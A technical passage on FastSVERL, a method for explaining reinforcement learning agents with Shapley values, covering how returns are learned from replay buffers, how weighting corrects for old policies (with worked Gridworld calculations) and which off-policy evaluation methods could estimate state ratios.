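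Faster explanations can also be less accurate. *GRAIL* (2026) applies FastSHAP's training method to time series and divides credit among groups of neighbouring measurements. The trained network is about 1,000 times faster than the exact calculation. It remains competitive on real data with a clear structure, but is less faithful on artificial data with a weak signal. Similar grouping could help in Mastermind, where treating each guess as one player would reduce 36 features to six. The exact calculation would then need only 64 coalition values, which would make the Shapley model unnecessary.

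### Continuous states and human readers

All of these games have discrete features. Beechey and Şimşek regard continuous states as a major challenge, since a record of experience covers them only sparsely. A characteristic model does not need exact matches, because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. But if each position or velocity value occurs only once in the record, a large network can memorise which state each value came from. It then treats any one feature as enough to identify the state, the failure Sundararajan and Najmi described for exact matching. Testing the network on states left out of training would reveal this.

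*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses kernel functions, which measure how similar two inputs are, to represent the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. This also avoids exact matching, but the result depends on how the user defines similarity.

Images cause a different problem. To explain agents that play Atari games, Qian and colleagues used a network to compress each screen into 16 numbers, then calculated Shapley values for those numbers. In principle this makes the number of features manageable, but the numbers have no clear meaning, so a large Shapley value for feature 13 explains little to a person. The result was more useful to an engineer for a simulated lunar lander, whose eight features are physical quantities: vertical velocity had the greatest influence in all three agents they trained.

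No published study has yet tested FastSVERL with human readers. *BXRL* notes that FastSVERL's networks introduce approximation error. It also calls for user studies of explanations in general, citing a review which found that researchers rarely measure whether people understand or prefer them. Qian and colleagues ran a study with 50 participants, but it tested a decision tree that imitated the agent, not the Shapley values. Participants had to work out which action the tree would choose. The four questions, as published, give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the first branch of the published tree depends on feature 13, so it is unclear how anyone could have followed the tree to an answer.

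## Replay buffers: explaining an agent from stored experience

Many agents keep a *replay buffer*, a store of transitions from training, and learn from each transition many times. FastSVERL can use the same buffer to learn the altered returns that outcome explanations require. It can also train its other networks from the buffer when new episodes are impossible, but then it has to correct for earlier versions of the agent having visited states at different frequencies.

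### One network for all the altered returns

The outcome game requires a return for every pair of state and coalition. Beechey and colleagues pointed out that any standard reinforcement learning method can estimate one such return. FastSVERL estimates all of them with a single network, which takes the explained state $s_e$ and the coalition $C$ as extra inputs. Its output $V(s \mid s_e, C)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that observes only the features in $C$ whenever it is in $s_e$ and acts normally everywhere else. The coalition's value is $V(s_e \mid s_e, C)$.

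As in Q-learning, the network learns by temporal-difference updates, whose target is the reward plus the estimate for the next state. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C;\beta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V'$ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target steady between periodic refreshes.

Square 1 of Gridworld-B shows how this replaces the transition dynamics. An agent that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, hits the wall and stays where it is, so the target is $-1 + V$. With probability 1/7 it goes east to square 2, whose value is 7, so the target is 6. The average target is

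$$\tfrac67(-1 + V) + \tfrac17 \cdot 6 = \tfrac67 V.$$

The estimate stops changing only when it equals its average target, which requires $V = 0$. This matches the return calculated earlier from the map, but here the wall affects the estimate only through recorded collisions.

In the on-policy version, the agent collects new transitions while sometimes acting on partial information. At each step:

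1. Draw a state $s_e$ to explain, for example from the replay buffer, and a coalition $C$.
2. If the agent happens to be in $s_e$, choose its action with the behaviour characteristic model, given only the features in $C$. Otherwise, follow the normal policy.
3. Store the transition together with $s_e$ and $C$.

The altered behaviour appears only when the drawn state matches the current one. If an agent spends equal time in each of 400 positions, this happens in one step out of 400. Drawing the current state more often would help, and it would not bias the estimates, because the network takes $s_e$ and $C$ as inputs.

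The off-policy version collects nothing new. It learns the value of each action, $Q(s, a \mid s_e, C)$, from stored transitions, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma Q'(s', a' \mid s_e, C) - Q(s, a \mid s_e, C;\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

The stored transition supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. The next action $a'$ is a fresh draw from the altered policy, which requires running a network but not the environment. The value of the coalition is then

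$$\tilde v_{s_e}^\pi(C) \approx \sum_a \tilde\pi_{s_e}^a(C)\, Q(s_e, a \mid s_e, C).$$

Any policy may have chosen the stored action, because the network estimates the return after that action. The same transition can therefore be used for every explained state and every coalition. However, the stored experience must include every action that the altered policy might take.

### A log without the wrong move

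Suppose the log comes only from the trained agent, which always goes east from square 1. The log then contains no example of going north from that square. The off-policy calculation still needs a value for that action, and the network will output one. In the log, going north from squares 2, 3 and 4 leads to returns of 7, 8 and 9, so the network might output 6 for square 1.

Going east from square 1 is also worth 6. Every coalition is then worth 6, whatever the probabilities of the two actions, and both coordinates get a Shapley value of 0. The correct values are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. If the network output 0 for the missing action instead, the values would be 4.57 and 0.57. Neither mistake would show up in the loss, because it covers only logged actions.

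A buffer from training is usually safer than a log of the finished agent, because an agent that is still learning tries many bad actions. Beechey and Şimşek used the agent's training experience for the off-policy version. But in a large environment, even a long training history may not include a particular mistake in a particular state, or the states that follow it.

### Accuracy of the learned returns

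In Mastermind-222, the return estimates and the outcome Shapley values both had mean squared errors below 0.01 with either version. The off-policy version converged faster, which Beechey and Şimşek expected because it reuses old experience. Errors from the behaviour characteristic model carried over to the return estimates, and from there to the Shapley values.

A typical error of 0.1 is less worrying here than it was for action probabilities. The agent's second and last guess earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, so good information can make a much larger difference than 0.1.

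But Mastermind is an easy test of this method. The agent makes decisions in only nine positions, with four possible guesses in each, so random exploration soon covers all 36 combinations. Each guess also fills a new row, so no position can recur within a game. As in Minesweeper, this makes the outcome value a weighted average of the ordinary action values, so an ordinary value network would be enough, without $s_e$ and $C$ as inputs. Those inputs matter in tasks such as Gridworld, where an agent can hit the same wall repeatedly. The networks reached a low error there too, but Gridworld is also small, with only two features and seven states.

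The return network is trained on targets that depend on its own estimates, and Beechey and Şimşek do not prove that it converges. Similar methods are known to converge when they use a table, but this is not known in general for deep networks.

This makes it hard to decide when to stop training the return network in the large Mastermind games, where its loss did not settle at a fixed value. Beechey and Şimşek gave the network as many updates as the agent's training had taken. The outcome Shapley models trained on its off-policy estimates converged after 560,000 to 680,000 updates, with final losses of 0.16 in Mastermind-443, 0.63 in Mastermind-453 and 0.76 in Mastermind-463. As with the other explanations, these losses do not show whether the Shapley values are accurate.

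Only the on-policy version can leave out the behaviour characteristic model, because the agent can act as if it were in a randomly drawn matching state. The off-policy version needs the action probabilities themselves for its final weighted average. Leaving out the model would also save little computation here, because most of it goes into learning the returns.

### Correcting for old policies

The off-policy version needs no new episodes for the returns, but it relies on a behaviour characteristic model that must be trained on states in proportion to how often the explained policy visits them. If the agent can no longer run, the only available states may be those that earlier policies visited.

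Let $p^{\mathcal B}(s)$ be the share of state $s$ in the buffer and $\ell(s)$ the loss for that state. The loss that training should minimise is an average over the explained policy's steady-state distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $p^{\mathcal B}(s)$ turns it into an average over the buffer:

$$\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s p^{\mathcal B}(s)\,\frac{p^\pi(s)}{p^{\mathcal B}(s)}\,\ell(s).$$

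The exact weight for a stored state is therefore $p^\pi(s)/p^{\mathcal B}(s)$. A state that makes up 10% of the explained policy's experience but only 2% of the buffer gets a weight of 5. This reweighting is valid as long as the buffer includes every state the explained policy visits. It is an example of *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another.

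The difficulty is that neither frequency is known, and $p^\pi(s)$ depends on the transition dynamics. Beechey and Şimşek therefore replace the ratio of state frequencies with a ratio of action probabilities,

$$\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that chose the stored action $a_t$. This ratio is easy to calculate if the buffer records the old probabilities. But it answers a different question. As *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (2019) describes it, the ratio adjusts the action probabilities in a given state, so that an update has the same expectation as if the target policy had chosen the action.

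The loss $\ell(s)$ here does not depend on the stored action. If $\pi_t$ gives every action some probability, the average weight in any state is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_t(s,a)} = \sum_a \pi(s,a) = 1.$$

So in expectation the substitute leaves every state with the share it already had in the buffer.

### What the substitute does in Gridworld

We can calculate the size of the resulting error for Gridworld. Beechey and Şimşek use the same route as in Gridworld-B but add square 5 to the west of square 4. The best policy never enters square 5.

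 Suppose the buffer comes from an early policy that chose each of the four directions with probability 1/4. The table compares the exact weights with the average of the substitute:

| Square | Share of the buffer | Share under the explained policy | Exact weight | Average substitute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 14.3% | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 31.4% | 28.6% | 0.91 | 1 |
| 3 | 19.6% | 28.6% | 1.46 | 1 |
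| 4 | 7.8% | 28.6% | 3.64 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

In square 1, for example, the explained policy always goes east. A stored move east gets a weight of 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 and any other move gets 0, so the weights average 1. But the random policy spent far too much time in square 1, and the weights don't correct for that.

A characteristic model trained perfectly with these weights would predict a 63% probability of going north when neither coordinate is known, instead of the correct 86%. An uninformed agent in square 1 would also seem to escape from the wall much sooner than it should, with an expected return of 4.3 instead of 0. The outcome shares would be 1.2 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$, instead of 4 and 2.

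### The reported gains

Beechey and Şimşek nevertheless found that weighting helped in Mastermind-222. They trained behaviour and prediction characteristic models on fresh experience from the final policy, the unweighted training buffer, and the weighted training buffer. Error was lowest with fresh experience and highest with the unweighted buffer.

The Gridworld experiments also compared raw weights with normalised weights, where each weight is divided by the sum of the weights in its batch. Raw weights gave a larger error than no weights. Normalised weights gave the smallest error, so the Mastermind experiments used them too.

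The result for raw weights matches the calculation, since these weights leave the expected loss unchanged and add noise. The calculation does not explain the improvement from normalised weights, which has at least two other possible explanations.

Normalising the weights can itself change the balance between states. Suppose an old policy had only a 1 in 80 chance of taking the action that the explained policy would take in some state. The raw weight is 80 once in 80 visits and 0 otherwise. In a batch of 100 where all the other weights are 1, normalising turns the 80 into 80/179, or 0.45. The average over 80 visits is 0.0056, compared with 0.01 for an equal share. States where the old and new policies disagree this strongly lose almost half of their influence. Many of them probably date from early in training, so the reweighted data may be closer to the explained policy's experience. The effect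 is much weaker when the weights are moderate, as they are for a uniformly random policy with four actions.

The other possible explanation is how the experiments recorded the past policies. The paper describes these policies as known but does not say how their probabilities were stored. If each past policy was treated as deterministic, with a probability of 1 for its preferred action, the ratio would be 1 where that policy agreed with the explained one and 0 where it did not. The weights would then remove whole groups of states and would no longer average 1. The calculation therefore shows that the substitute does not estimate the state ratio, but not that the reported gains are an accident.

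The clipping experiment supports the same conclusion. Beechey and Şimşek clipped the Gridworld weights to between $1-c$ and $1+c$, with $c$ set to 0.99, 0.995 or 0.998. Accuracy was highest with unclipped weights, fell as clipping tightened, and was lowest with no weighting ($c = 0$). The three upper limits are almost identical, so the differences presumably come from the lower limits of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. If so, part of the benefit of weighting came from giving some samples almost no weight, which would happen under both candidate explanations.

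Normalising action ratios also matters in other work. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) estimates returns in four simulated robot tasks. With the target policy's exact probabilities, mean squared errors were between 5.8 and 281 for raw ratios and between 0.004 and 0.24 for normalised ratios. Normalising reduced the error by a factor of at least about 700 in every task.

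### Estimating the state ratio itself

Research on *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would perform from data gathered by others, has produced methods for estimating the missing ratio. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, write the full weight for a stored state and action as a product:

$$\frac{p^\pi(s)}{p^{\pi_0}(s)} \times \frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_0(s,a)},$$

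where $\pi_0$ is the policy that gathered the data. FastSVERL's substitute keeps the second factor and drops the first, which is the one that a loss over states requires.

The first factor must satisfy a balance condition. Write $w(s)$ for the state weight. For every state $s'$, the average of

$$w(s)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_0(s,a)}$$

over the stored transitions that lead into $s'$ must equal $w(s')$. In the random Gridworld data, 40% of the transitions into square 3 come from square 2 by a move north, which has an action ratio of 4. The rest are collisions with a wall and moves south from square 4, which the explained policy never makes, so their ratio is 0. The condition gives $w(3) = 0.4 \times 4 \times w(2) = 1.6\,w(2)$, which agrees with the exact weights in the table. The same calculation gives $w(4) = 2.5\,w(3)$. Nobody has to know the transition probabilities, because the stored next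 states contain enough information about them.

Such tallies work only if the buffer contains many transitions into each state. When nearly every state is new, Liu and colleagues train two functions against each other. One proposes the weights, and the other searches for a pattern of states where the condition fails:

$$\min_w \max_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_0(s,a)} - w(s')\Big) f(s')\Big]^2.$$

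The weights must average to 1, since otherwise setting them all to 0 would satisfy the condition.

Liu and colleagues also give an example in which an agent moves around a circle of states. The old policy mostly goes clockwise and the new one mostly goes anticlockwise. By symmetry, both policies spend the same share of time in each state, so the correct state weight is 1 everywhere. If each policy follows its preferred direction 90% of the time, the action ratios are 9 and 1/9. Weighting the stored states by these ratios would only add noise to an explanation of the new policy, since the states already have the right frequencies.

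This method assumes a single known policy $\pi_0$, but a replay buffer mixes data from thousands of versions of an agent. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removes this assumption and uses no action ratios. It starts from the expression $\tfrac12 m x^2 - n x$, where $m$ is the frequency of a state and action in the buffer and $n$ is their frequency under the explained policy. The expression is smallest at $x = n/m$, the ratio of the two frequencies. However, averaging the second term seems to require data from the explained policy.

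To avoid this, they treat $x(s,a)$ as if it were a reward and let $\nu(s,a)$ be the corresponding value function, so that $x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$. The average reward that a policy collects over a discounted episode follows from the value at the start, so the problem becomes

$$\min_\nu\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal B}\Big[\big(\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\big)^2\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

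The first average uses stored transitions, and the second uses starting states $s_0$. The actions $a'$ and $a_0$ come from querying the explained policy. At the minimum, the expression inside the square equals the desired ratio. In random environments, squaring an estimate based on one sampled next state would bias the result, so Nachum and colleagues train a second network alongside the first, which outputs the ratio.

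The result is a weight for each state-action pair. FastSVERL could use these weights directly, because averaging them over the stored actions in a state gives the correct weight for that state.

The derivation of *DualDICE* requires a discount factor below 1, which gives more weight to states near the start of an episode. The steady-state distribution in SVERL is undiscounted. *GenDICE* (2020) covers both the discounted and undiscounted cases and, like *DualDICE*, doesn't require knowledge of the old policies. *Average-DICE* (2025) estimates the state ratio by regression.

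The two factors are easy to confuse, even in this field. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a variant called SemiDICE corrects for the policy's actions but not for its state frequencies. The paper adds a separate step to extract the state ratio, which is needed to estimate a policy's costs correctly.

Earlier work has also reweighted replay buffers in this way. In *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020) used an estimated ratio to favour stored experience that was likely under the current policy. With this weighting, two standard learning algorithms needed less experience on a set of simulated control tasks. FastSVERL needs a similar weighting, but Beechey and Şimşek did not test any estimate of the state ratio.

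Marginalized importance weighting can still be statistically difficult and unstable, according to *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The data contain no correct examples of the ratios these methods estimate, so there is no standard test on held-out data for choosing between two estimates. Using these methods to explain an agent would also add another network whose errors carry over to the Shapley values.

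No weighting method can supply states that are missing from the buffer. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, notes that the ratio of long-run frequencies must be finite, which it is not if the explained policy visits a state that the data never include. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to 0 in such cases, which leaves the state out of every average in an explanation. If the early Gridworld policy had never reached square 4, even the best possible weights would describe an agent that spends no time there, and the probability of going north with neither coordinate known would be 80% instead of 86%.

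Beechey and Şimşek recommend collecting some more experience near the end of training, when the agent's policies resemble the final one. This improves coverage and reduces the need for large corrections. With enough of these late transitions, discarding the older ones may be simpler than weighting them.

### Explaining an agent while it learns

Old data also make it harder to explain an agent throughout training, because the buffer still holds experience from earlier policies. Unlike sampled estimates, FastSVERL's networks can continue from their previous state after each policy change, using the same transitions as the agent and the same action-ratio weights.

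Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent together with its explanation networks, giving those networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates per policy update. In Mastermind-222, the prediction Shapley values had a low error at the start in all four cases, but this did not yet show that the method worked. An untrained agent's estimates hardly depend on the features, so the true Shapley values and the untrained Shapley model's outputs were both close to 0.

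With one or two updates per policy update, the error then rose sharply at about the time the agent's expected return rose. The policy was changing faster than the explanation networks could follow. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low throughout. The results for the other kinds of explanation were similar, except that the number of updates made little difference for behaviour explanations in Gridworld. Beechey and Şimşek suggest that the error there was already small and that the rest may have come from the off-policy data.

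Extra updates help a network fit its targets, but they cannot correct a target based on the wrong mixture of states. In the Gridworld calculation, a characteristic model trained on the random policy's buffer would settle at a 63% chance of going north, no matter how many updates it received.

The extra computation can be considerable, since at the highest setting the explanation networks are updated 50 times for every update to the agent. Beechey and Şimşek expect less difficulty with algorithms such as PPO, which limit how far the policy moves at each step. Their experiment used a deep Q-network, which is probably a harder case because its preferred action can change abruptly when two estimated returns are close. One could save computation by giving the explanation networks extra updates only when the policy's outputs on stored states have changed noticeably.
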